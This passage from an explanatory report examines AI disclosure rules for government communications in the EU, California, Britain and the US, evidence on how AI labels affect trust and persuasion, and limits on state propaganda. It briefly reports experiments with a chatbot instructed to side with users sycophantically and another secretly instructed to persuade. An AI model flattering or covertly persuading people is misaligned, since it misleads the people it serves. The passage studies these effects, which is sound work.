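State assembly member Tri Ta introduced AB 2412 in February 2026. The version that the Assembly passed by 73 votes to 0 on 4 May required the disclaimer on both individual messages and general public announcements. According to the committee's analysis, this included any public-facing material that staff had drafted with generative AI. Legislative staff expected the cost to be minor, because agencies could mostly comply by changing the settings of existing systems.

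A Senate amendment of 16 June limited the bill's disclaimer to cases where an agency uses AI "instead of a natural person", according to CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions and votes. Under the amendment, using AI to help draft a communication doesn't count. An agency would still have needed a disclaimer on an announcement that a model wrote and sent on its own, but a press officer could have edited a ChatGPT draft and published it without one.

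The amendment would also have settled, in the agencies' favour, whether letters need a disclaimer. The bill was meant to extend disclosure, but it could have ended disclosure for letters that arguably need a disclaimer now.

The Senate committee cancelled its final hearing on 26 June at Ta's request. CalMatters lists no later action, and the legislature's two-year session ended on 30 November, so the bill cannot pass unless someone introduces it again. The 2025 law is unchanged.

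Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires government agencies to tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI system, before or at the time of the interaction. Agencies must do this even if the AI is obvious, but they can give the notice through a link. The rule covers chatbots and voice assistants, not letters or press releases.

### What the EU requires

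Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure that users are told they are dealing with a chatbot and that generated content carries machine-readable marks. Deployers must label deepfakes and some published texts. A public body can be both, and probably is if it has a chatbot developed and launches it under its own name, as a Polish ministry did with the assistant in mObywatel.

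The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but regulators will probably use them as a starting point.

A chatbot has to tell people that they are dealing with AI by the start of the conversation. The law makes an exception where this is obvious, but the Commission says the exception doesn't apply to services open to the general public, because their users include children and people who know little about AI. The notice has to be specific, so calling the chatbot an "assistant" isn't enough, and a line in the terms and conditions isn't enough either. One notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier areas such as legal assistance, health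 advice and complaints, which account for much of what people use government chatbots for.

The second duty requires providers to put hidden, machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video, and to make a way of detecting them available. An amendment to the AI Act, described in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), gave providers of systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply. That grace period, which has now ended, never applied to chatbot notices or visible labels.

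Marks work poorly in short texts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, puts the minimum length for even basic reliability at about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. A text message about a flood or a vaccination is usually much shorter. Platforms and editing tools can also strip marks from images.

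The AI Act defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower needs no label, because such a scene could not plausibly exist. An EU ministry that used an invented but lifelike spokeswoman, like Ukraine's Victoria Shi, would have to label her videos even though she impersonates nobody.

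Evidently satirical or artistic works have a lighter duty, under which the label must not spoil the work. When a picture is both informative and creative, the Commission applies the full duty. A government in the EU that altered an arrest photograph with AI, as the White House appears to have done, would therefore struggle to defend it as a meme, because the picture also reported a real arrest. On the Commission's reading, the rule also covers deployers outside the EU that post deepfakes on the open internet, though a European regulator seems unlikely to fine the White House.

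Companies that break Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for the EU's own institutions is €750,000. Each member state decides to what extent its regulators can fine its public authorities, so a national ministry may face no fine.

### Is a letter a published text?

Deployers must label AI-generated text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. These matters include public administration, health and safety, so most government announcements qualify. The rule doesn't cover letters because they are not published. The Commission considers a text published if a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, whether all at once or one after another. It gives private correspondence for professional purposes as an example of unpublished text.

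The rule doesn't cover a letter about one person's benefit claim, because the letter has only one intended reader. It doesn't cover a chatbot's answer to one user either, but the notice at the start of the conversation does. Several kinds of letter are harder to classify.

Suppose a pensions ministry sends the same AI-written circular to ten million households. Every copy has a name on it, but the readers are numerous and unrelated, not a private group. The circular looks much more like a publication than correspondence, and the ministry would be wise to treat it as a publication.

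If a ministry uses a model to write each household a different letter about the same reform, each letter has only one reader. The ministry has then arguably published nothing, even though its campaign has reached the whole country. On this reading, tailoring a campaign would exempt it from the rule on labels as well as make it harder for outsiders to check.

In a third case, a model writes and sends a letter about someone's benefits, and no official reads it. The text rule still doesn't apply, because it covers only publications. The chatbot rule might apply. In the Commission's examples, an email from an AI agent should carry an AI label at the top, but an AI reply needs no notice if staff properly review it and send it themselves. However, the chatbot rule covers only systems capable of a two-way exchange, so neither rule seems to apply to a paper letter that nobody can answer.

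Other rules partly fill this gap. EU data protection law gives people rights when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. From 2 December 2027, deployers of "high-risk" AI systems that make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people that the system is being used. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The duty to tell people won't apply to a model that only writes the letter, but it probably would apply to one that also proposes the outcome, as in Nevada's unemployment appeals.

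### What counts as human review

A published text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission requires the reviewer to have relevant knowledge, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content, and review by an AI system don't qualify.

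The exemption no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the sign-off. For example, if an official carefully checks a press release and a colleague then asks a chatbot to turn it into a punchier social media post, the post needs a label unless somebody reviews it again.

The heatwave campaign with 120 messages in six languages shows how much work this could involve. If a manager checks only the 20 versions in one language, the other 100 may need labels. The guidelines are unclear about translations. They treat AI translation as light editing that needs no machine-readable mark, but their examples of exempt texts include a translation that a person has reviewed. This suggests that an unreviewed translation may need a label.

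Several of the Commission's examples involve public bodies. A weather institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media must label it unless someone has reviewed it. A public safety warning needs no label if an official approves it first and the civil protection agency takes responsibility for it. In an emergency, an official may have only a minute to approve a warning, which is hardly enough to check the facts. The agency can instead send the warning immediately with a label.

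A separate exemption lets the police publish an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat without reviewing or labelling it, if the law authorises them to use AI to prevent crime. Mistakes in such a warning would be among the most harmful in any government message, because false details could cause panic.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found it adequate on 8 July, so signatories can use it to show that they comply. Organisations that don't sign must show compliance in other ways and can expect more questions from regulators.

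The code gives designers instructions for meeting the duty to label. The label's main element is the capital letters "AI", and the Commission offers free icons that read "AI generated" and "AI modified". In user tests, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer than those without. On a text, the label goes in a place such as the top or near the headline. On a video, it appears at the start and again at regular intervals where possible, or at least after every interruption, because viewers may join late or see only a clip. An audio deepfake opens with a short spoken disclaimer.

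Signatories that rely on human review must have a written policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review. They must also publish contact details. But the code doesn't require them to document the review of any individual text.

Few governments have signed. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 219 had signed the part for deployers. Those 219 include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania, Barcelona Provincial Council and Harghita County Council in Romania, but no national ministry. The signatories to the part for providers are more relevant to governments, because they include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models run many official chatbots.

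Before the final guidelines came out, Garina (2026) argued in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that enforcement was very uncertain because much depends on how national regulators judge individual cases. The guidelines answer some of her questions, such as what counts as a deepfake, but only actual cases will show how closely a regulator examines its own government.

### Registers of systems

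Britain relies on a register to disclose government use of AI, and has no general law that makes public bodies label AI-written messages. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, departments publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with people directly. The record explains what the tool does, who is responsible for it and how staff oversee it. Much of what is publicly known about GOV.UK Chat, the benefits department's letter scanner and the prosecution service's drafting tool comes from these records.

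A record describes a system, so it doesn't show whether AI was used to write a particular message. Someone who gets a letter from the Crown Prosecution Service can find out that the service has been testing a drafting tool and that staff approve each letter, but not whether the tool drafted theirs. Records also become outdated when a department changes the model or its instructions.

The Government Communication Service also introduced its own generative AI policy to staff in May 2024 and made it public that September, according to WiredGov's *GCS Innovating with Impact Strategy* (2024). The policy bans sending AI-written messages to the public without human oversight, which is stricter than the EU rule allowing them with a label. Once staff have checked a message, readers will usually see no sign that AI was used. Local councils write their own policies. A template from Socitm, an association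 of public-sector technology professionals, calls for disclosure to those affected "where it is necessary and appropriate", which leaves each council to decide when that is.

Australia's federal agencies each publish an AI transparency statement under a government policy that took effect in September 2024. The statement explains why the agency uses AI, how it monitors the results, and whether the public may interact directly with AI or be significantly affected by it without a human in between. A single statement covers the whole agency, so it usually gives less detail about each tool than a British record does.

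In the United States, an April 2025 budget office memorandum requires federal agencies to list their AI uses. For "high-impact" uses, it also requires testing, human oversight and a chance to appeal, but it doesn't require agencies to label AI-written messages. It replaced a 2024 memorandum that required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to certain decisions against them.

Registers mainly help journalists, auditors and researchers, who can use them to find out what to ask about. Someone who receives a confusing letter is unlikely to look for a register.

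### Four messages under three sets of rules

The table shows what the recipient of four typical messages would be told. The California column covers only section 11549.66.

| Message | California | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer about a benefit | Disclaimer throughout the chat, and a route to a human | Notice at the start, and a hidden mark in longer answers | No general legal duty, but a public record of the chatbot |
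| Letter about one person's claim, drafted by a model and reviewed | Disclaimer at the top on a broad reading of the law | No label, but a hidden mark in longer letters | No label, but sometimes a public record of the tool |
| Press release written by a model and not reviewed | No disclaimer | Label near the headline | Government policy rules out sending it |
| Realistic AI-generated video for a public campaign | No disclaimer | Visible label at the start and at intervals, and a hidden mark | No general duty to label it |

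Of the letter, the press release and the video, California's rules cover only the letter and the EU's cover only the other two. An agency that followed both sets of rules would label all four messages. The British approach depends on officials checking messages before they go out, and recipients have little way of knowing whether anyone checked.

### What the review exemption hides

The EU's exemption gives a ministry a reason to check its texts, because it has to label a model's draft that it publishes unless someone has checked the facts. On a broad reading, California's law gives no such reason, because a letter needs the same disclaimer whether or not an official reviewed it.

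The reward works only if ministries want to avoid labels and expect a regulator to notice a missing one. How much they want to avoid labels depends on how readers react to them. The chance of detection is probably low, because the code doesn't require records of individual reviews. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises organisations to document their editorial workflows, but a regulator who asks whether anyone checked a particular press release may get only a general policy. Anyone can file a complaint, but an unlabelled text gives readers little evidence to base one on.

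Sometimes the text itself shows that nobody checked it properly. If an EU ministry published an unlabelled AI-written report citing invented studies, like those in the "Make America Healthy Again" report, it could hardly claim that a competent person had checked the facts.

The exemption also means that people will rarely see a label on official text. Press offices already have someone who approves each release, and if that person checks it properly, the text needs no label. Readers of an unlabelled text therefore can't tell whether a person wrote it, a model wrote it and an expert checked it, or the ministry broke the rule. A label on official text will mostly mean that nobody checked it, even though the code describes labels as information about a text's origin rather than its trustworthiness.

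Human review doesn't remove the provider's duty to include a machine-readable mark, so a journalist could run an unlabelled press release through a detection tool and find that a model wrote it. This is only a partial remedy, because a thorough edit can weaken or destroy the mark. The most carefully checked texts may therefore be the hardest to detect.

There is still a good case for the exemption. Officials have long signed letters and given speeches that others drafted, and the public holds them responsible for the content. Labelling everything that involved AI would also make labels so common that people would ignore them. The California committee cited a survey in which 53% of state employees said they used generative AI at work.

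This argument is convincing for press releases, which journalists and opponents read closely. It is weaker for letters about a person's own case, because the recipient may be the only outsider who reads the letter, and reviewers miss some errors. A label alone wouldn't help that person much. The agency would help more by noting in the case file whether a model drafted the letter, who checked it and what they changed, and by giving the recipient this note on request or in an appeal. The note would take a few seconds per letter to write and would have answered Elsbury's question without a tribunal.

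## What disclosure does to trust and to persuasion

Laws on AI disclosure are based on the assumption that people are better off knowing when a model wrote the message they are reading. Researchers have tested the effects of disclosure by giving people the same text with and without a label. Their results seem to conflict, mainly because the researchers measured different things.

Suppose a council writes to a tenant that her housing support will fall by £40 a month, and a line at the top discloses that AI wrote the letter. The disclosure might reduce her trust in the council, her belief that £40 is the right figure, or both. Well-judged reliance would help her most, meaning that she accepts the letter if the figure is right and challenges it if it's wrong. A label can change her trust, her belief or how well she judges when to rely on the letter without changing the other two.

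### What senders lose by disclosing

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. People consistently trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for a task such as grading. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, whatever the wording, and even when participants already knew about the AI use.

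Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a feeling that handing work to AI is not a legitimate way to do it. This differs from a general dislike of machines. According to Glessmer (2025), an academic who summarised the article, participants trusted a person who used AI less than an AI that worked alone.

People also infer less about whether a sender is warm or cold from a message with an AI label, according to experiments on apologies and accusations in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025). This matters when a council apologises for stopping someone's benefits by mistake, because part of the value of an apology is that somebody took the trouble to write it. The label would probably matter less on a parking fine, which few people read for signs of warmth.

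The reason an organisation gives for using AI may matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study of AI-generated news images in which people responded better when the publisher said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. With either explanation, people trusted the publisher less than if it had used photographs. Governments usually justify AI by the staff time it saves, which is closer to the reason people liked less.

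### What happens to the message

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

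Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no clear difference. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than those who saw no label, with a plausible range from 1.7 points less to 2 points more. Even a 1.7-point reduction would be less than a fifth of the average effect. The labels also did not clearly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, although 95% of those who saw the AI label believed the label.

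The experiment had no control group that read something irrelevant, so some of the 9.7 points may have come from answering the same question twice. That does not affect the comparison between labels, but the labels' wording might, since "expert AI model" is more flattering than the "AI generated" on the European Commission's icons. Older participants' views moved about 3 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert, which might matter to a pensions ministry.

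Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. When Bai and colleagues tested AI messages in late 2022, about 94% of readers assumed a human author. The two surveys may have asked the question differently, but if readers already suspect AI, they learn less from a label.

British evidence is less favourable to labels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteer panels in most such experiments. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a one-sentence disclosure that ChatGPT had generated it.

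That sentence lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 on a 5-point scale, or about 4 points out of 100, and lowered interest in the policy by about 3 points out of 100. Support for basic income was practically the same in both groups. But everyone read the article and nobody gave an opinion beforehand, so the study can't show whether the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, the label had no persuasive effect to reduce. The study by Gallegos and colleagues is therefore better evidence about changes of opinion, and the British study is better evidence about perceived accuracy.

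Wang and colleagues also gave half the participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. This made the label less damaging, contrary to their expectation. Judging by their figures, the label lowered ratings on the accuracy scale by about 0.24 points without the explanation and about 0.08 with it. When they ran the survey in mid-2024, many British people had heard little about generative AI, so the penalty may have shrunk since.

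### Why a sender can lose trust when the message doesn't

A label gives readers information about a message's author but not about its argument, so someone who learns that a model wrote a case for paying college athletes can still find it convincing. Schilke and Reimann asked about a particular person who had disclosed using AI, while the messages in the American persuasion study had no named sender, so readers had no particular person to think less of.

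Other studies have found that disclosure can lower people's opinion of the source without changing how they respond to the message. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment where readers trusted the quality of a text equally with and without an AI label, but thought that creators who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites a similar finding that people who learned that advice came from an AI rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to follow the advice or pass it on.

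The same survey cites an experiment that seems to contradict this. Participants rated arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label, but such ratings are a poor guide to whether anyone's opinion changes.

Labels offer little protection against persuasion. If a ministry sent voters a one-sided leaflet before a referendum and correctly labelled it as written by a language model, the leaflet would probably change about as many minds as an unlabelled one. The label would still tell readers how the ministry works, and it could tell them how to reach a human. But labelling penalises the honest sender, who loses some trust, while a sender who omits the label keeps both the trust and the persuasive effect.

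### When the sender is a government

Most of this research concerns colleagues, news sites or anonymous authors. In an early exception, published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell tested letters from legislators. According to the GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023), each participant read four replies to a constituent. Three involved AI, with different amounts of human work, and the fourth was either a human-written reply or a standard form letter. Some participants learned which replies AI had drafted. Participants then rated whether "the legislator can be trusted".

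Replies involving AI earned more trust than the form letter, especially when a person had overseen them. Schilke and Reimann compared people who disclosed AI use with people who didn't. But many public bodies now send templates, and a labelled AI letter that answers the question might still earn more trust than a template. Legislators differ from agencies, though, because voters write to them hoping for attention and sympathy, whereas a reply from a benefits office often contains a decision.

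In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2025) took 20 real exchanges between residents and Chinese local governments from a national message board and had GPT-4o rewrite the official replies to be clearer, politer and more sympathetic. Each of 220 citizens rated six replies, half of them rewritten.

The rewritten replies raised people's trust in government by about 0.27 points on a 5-point scale, or 7 points out of 100. Ratings of politeness rose by 0.34 but ratings of clarity by only 0.10, so most of the gain probably came from tone, which doesn't show whether a reply is correct. The instructions also let the model reassure people by outlining the steps officials were taking, which is risky if the model describes steps nobody has planned. The participants were mostly young and urban, and none was over 65.

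Zhang and Nie don't describe any group that was told about the AI's role, so their result shows what an agency might gain from using AI without disclosing it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* cites a study in which vaccine messages were labeled with their supposed source. People liked messages less with an AI label than with one naming a human authority, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The comparison doesn't cover what a real health agency would do, which is put its own name on the message and add that AI had helped.

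Telling people about AI use can also raise their trust in government. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read that AI brought tangible benefits in routine government tasks trusted the government more than people who read that humans did the work alone. The estimated effect was 0.36, and trust remained moderate. The paper also describes trade-offs, including a feeling of lost control. Participants read a favourable description of AI in general, whereas a disclaimer on a benefits letter doesn't describe any advantages of AI and concerns the reader's own money.

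None of these experiments randomly varied whether a letter from a public agency disclosed AI use. The closest evidence suggests that an agency should at least explain what the AI did and what a person did. *Unspectacular Feed* cites Altay and Gilardi's finding that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated partly because they assume no human was involved. If a caseworker did check the letter, a line such as "AI drafted this letter and a caseworker checked it against your file" would correct that assumption.

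### Warnings and well-judged reliance

Lower trust is useful only if users doubt inaccurate answers more often than accurate ones. GOV.UK Chat's answers are accurate about 90% of the time. Suppose a warning makes users doubt one answer in five at random. Out of 100 answers, they would on average doubt 18 accurate ones and 2 inaccurate ones, and accept 72 accurate ones and 8 inaccurate ones. The answers they accept would still be 90% accurate, the same as before the warning.

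Telling people that a chatbot is AI may not even change how much they trust it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, perhaps because most people already knew they were talking to an AI.

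Stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. These lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but users remained about as convinced that they were right and about as unwilling to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, since the plausible range for the banners' effect on users' belief that they were right includes a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations. Flattery may also be harder to resist than a false claim about tax, because people want to believe it.

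Longer, more specific warnings affect trust more. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, assigned 500 American adults to different warnings about using chatbots for health information. One group of 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each of which described one risk, gave an example of a bad reply and explained what was wrong with it. Some sets covered general risks and others health-specific risks, and some also explained how language models work. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations.

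Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the generic line and 2.73 with the cards, a gap equal to 10 points on a 100-point scale. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, while the explanations of how models work made no clear difference. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions.

But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In their comments, many people said they would verify important information, but few wrote what they would check or how. Those who knew least about language models started with the most trust and confidence. The cards brought them closer to everyone else, and only people who already understood the technology became more confident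 in their decisions.

Zhou and colleagues did not ask participants to tell correct answers from wrong ones, so even a rise in confidence would not have proved that people had become better at judging when to rely on the answers. The experiment also gave people one set of warnings on one day and recruited them from an online panel.

Some of this probably applies to government services. People who ask about a benefit, like people who ask about a symptom, often can't check the answer themselves, and a mistake can do them harm. The extra effect of health-specific cards suggests that a warning about tax or benefits would work better than a general one. However, participants were judging general assistants such as ChatGPT, which draw on a wide range of sources, while an official chatbot may answer only from government pages and carries a name that many people trust. Citizens renewing a parking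 permit also won't read through a set of cards.

An official chatbot can link to the page that settles the question, so its warning can tell people what to do. The pensioner who asked GOV.UK Chat about the heating payment needed to know that the £35,000 limit counts all taxable income. "This answer assumes that your pension is your only income" would have helped more than a reminder that AI makes mistakes. *Unspectacular Feed* cites some evidence that detailed disclosures in news articles led readers to check sources more often. They also lowered trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred more detail.

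### How much people trust chatbots now

Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. For information on public services, 70.8% trusted AI chatbots at least somewhat, including 23.5% who trusted them very much. Trust was lower on elections, at 63%. On public services, respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots, and newspapers, television and social media less.

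Each person rated only two of six subjects, so about 640 people answered the question on public services. The survey matched the population by age, gender and region, but it recruited from an online panel, and about 68% of respondents used a chatbot at least weekly, compared with 35% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC in 2026. Regular users had more than three times the odds of trusting chatbots on public services. If the sample had the same share of weekly users as the Ipsos survey, the 70.8% would fall to roughly 62%, which is still a majority.

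The question was about chatbots in general, so the answers don't show how people would feel about a ministry using one to write to them. People may also support uses of AI that they don't trust. Purdue University describes a "trust paradox" in research on political communication, in which some people found AI untrustworthy but still backed its use, possibly because they expected it to improve or saw no good alternative.

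Stated trust is a poor target for an agency, because a citizen who trusts a chatbot "somewhat" might check every answer or none. In the experiment with the flattering chatbot, people reported less trust after a warning, but the chatbot still influenced them. An agency could learn more by recording whether people open the linked page, phone to confirm, or appeal against a decision that turns out to be wrong.

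### Disclose now or risk discovery later

An agency that discloses its use of AI can expect to lose some trust immediately. Staying quiet avoids that loss unless someone finds out, in which case the agency may lose more. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann write, in an account published by the University of Arizona, that exposure "erodes trust even more" than disclosure.

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust in an agency by 5 points out of 100, and being found out lowers it by 10. The agency then expects to lose less trust by staying silent whenever the chance of being found out is below one half. For any single letter, the chance is far lower. Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* reports that most people can't reliably recognise AI-generated text, even with detection tools, especially when it mixes human and AI writing.

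This reasoning might suit someone writing one cover letter, but not an agency that sends a million letters. If one reader in 100,000 finds out, ten people will know, and one of them may be a journalist whose story could reach everyone else who got a letter. HMRC faced some of this publicity over its tax credit letters when newspapers reported a "cover-up", even though it denied that the team had used generative AI.

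An agency that follows the rules can still lose trust when people find out it used AI. EU law doesn't require a label on a press release that an official has properly checked, but a reader who later learns that a model wrote it may feel deceived. Publishing a general statement on how the agency uses AI might help, but in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, knowing about the AI use beforehand did not prevent the loss of trust.

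Many experiments have measured how much trust is lost immediately after disclosure, though none tested letters from a public agency. There is less evidence that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does. It comes from an experiment by Schilke and Reimann, whose participants judged people and organisations, not an office they had relied on for years and couldn't leave. It is also unclear how long either loss lasts, and Schilke and Reimann think the penalty for disclosure may fade as AI becomes more common.

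An agency could easily test the effect of disclosure by adding one to a random half of its AI-drafted letters, then comparing complaints, phone calls and the number of mistakes that recipients report. It is much harder to test how citizens react when they discover undisclosed AI use, because the agency would have to hide its use of AI from them and then let them find out.

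## Where informing citizens becomes manipulating them

Labelling a message as AI-generated barely changes how persuasive it is, so a government can't justify a persuasive AI message just by labelling it. It also needs to answer the older question of how far a state may go in changing the opinions of the people it is accountable to.

Few people think a government should never try to persuade its citizens. A health ministry that knows a vaccine works but doesn't tell the public lets people die. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1977 that the government has a duty to inform the public. According to the German Federal Government's *Right to information*, the court reasoned that citizens can approve or reject a government's decisions only if they know enough to judge them.

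The same court had described the opposite danger in a 1966 ruling on party funding, whose main points appear in bpb's *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur Parteienfinanzierung* (1966). The court said that opinion has to form from the people towards the state, not the other way round, and that state bodies must in principle stay out of the process. An election is supposed to show whether people agree with their government. If a ministry spends public money to produce that agreement and then cites it as a mandate, the result partly reflects the ministry's campaign.

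### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A weakness may be a bias that everyone shares, or something particular to one person, such as debt or loneliness. Persuasion differs because it offers reasons the person can weigh. Coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, but its victim knows what is happening. Manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and colleagues consider the loss of autonomy a deeper harm, because someone else has steered the decision without the person noticing.

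The chatbot that Velez and colleagues secretly instructed to argue about basic income comes close to this definition, though it relied more on brief arguments than on people's weaknesses. A guilt trip fits it less easily, because "After everything I've done for you" can work even on people who see what the speaker is doing.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, therefore drops the requirement that manipulation be hidden. His *Rethinking Manipulation* defends the "indifference view", on which influence is manipulative when the influencer chooses a method only for its effect and isn't trying to reveal reasons to the other person. He used to call this carelessness, but found that the word suggested laziness rather than cunning.

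The two accounts disagree about a government that is open about its methods. Suppose a tax office publishes every version of its reminder letter and lets an algorithm switch people to whichever version brings in the most money. For Susser and colleagues, publication removes most of the problem. For Klenk it may not, because the algorithm chooses letters only by whether people pay, not by whether they understand why they owe the money. Klenk's account counts more abuses as manipulation, but it may also count harmless choices, such as a cheerful colour on a vaccination poster.

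### American limits on government propaganda

Since 1951, US spending laws have barred agencies from using public money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless Congress has authorised it. Congress has never defined the phrase, so GAO, its auditor, has worked out the meaning case by case. Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), a guide by a nonprofit group, sets out GAO's three categories of illegal communication:

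- **Covert:** the agency hides from the audience that it is the source.
- **Self-aggrandising:** the purpose is to glorify the agency or an official.
- **Purely partisan:** the material has no connection to the agency's duties, or is designed to help a party or candidate.

The clearest decisions are in the covert category. GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy--Video News Release* (2005) concerned ready-made news stories that the White House drug policy office sent to television stations. A hired narrator claimed to be "reporting". The stories reached more than 22 million households, and viewers, unlike the stations, didn't know who had made them.

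Ten years later, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a message that included the words "I support EPA's efforts", and 980 supporters' social media accounts posted it at the same time. Their friends and followers, up to 1.8 million people, couldn't tell that the agency had written it. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) found this illegal. It accepted a second campaign, whose prewritten posts ended with the agency's account name.

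GAO also cleared the Pentagon's briefings for retired officers who worked as television analysts. GAO's *Department of Defense--Retired Military Officers* found no evidence that the Pentagon had concealed the briefings or paid for favourable commentary. The Pentagon had supplied talking points rather than a finished message.

A language model could blur the difference between those two cases. Suppose an agency offers its supporters a tool that rewrites official talking points as a post in each person's own style. Every post is different, and each supporter approves their own. The reasoning in the EPA case still suggests a violation, because readers can't see who composed the words, but there is no identical text to reveal the campaign.

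The partisan category is narrower than it sounds. GAO's *Executive Agencies—Communications about the 2019 Fourth of July Events* (2020) cleared official messages about a celebration in Washington because they were not "devoid of any connection to an official function". By that standard, a tax letter with three paragraphs of instructions and one sentence praising the president might pass. None of the three categories depends on whether the message is true.

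Enforcement is slow. No federal agency monitors government public relations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda*, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO) usually acts when someone in Congress asks. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* explains that the executive branch doesn't consider itself bound by GAO's conclusions, and the Justice Department (2004) rejected GAO's view of unlabelled news stories. In autumn 2025, Democrats in Congress asked GAO to review a partisan video that the Department of Homeland Security had made during a government shutdown. The review was still under way the following March, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

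The US Department of Homeland Security signed a $20 million contract for television adverts praising President Trump shortly before the 2026 midterm elections. The adverts openly named their sender, each ending with "Paid for by the U.S. Government", according to the complaint by Common Cause (2026), a campaign group that sued on 7 October. Four days later, a New York judge ordered the government to cancel the remaining adverts, as CBS News' *Trump administration ordered to cancel taxpayer-funded TV ads* (2026) reports. The White House called them public service announcements, but in court the administration did not contest that they were "purely partisan", according to Raw Story's *'Purely partisan': Trump in judge's crosshairs after shutting down 'propaganda' ads* (2026).

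By then the adverts had run 13,972 times and used about $12.6 million, or 63% of the money, according to the plaintiffs' figures in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). In a parallel case, a judge in Washington, D.C., blocked some of the adverts until 25 November and then declined to extend the ban, mainly because the election was over. She still thought the Democrats were likely to prove that the spending was illegal (Swenson and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge declines to issue a long-term ban on taxpayer-funded, pro-Trump ads*). Opponents could sue quickly because the adverts were on national television, but they would not have seen the same messages in private chatbot conversations.

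The US Constitution adds little protection against manipulation by the government. Under the government speech doctrine, the First Amendment limits how the state treats other people's speech but doesn't require the state's own messages to be neutral. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court gave the example of wartime posters that urged people to enlist and buy war bonds, which the government didn't have to balance with posters urging them not to. Citizens can vote out a government whose messages they dislike, but this check weakens when each household gets a different letter.

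### German and British rules before a vote

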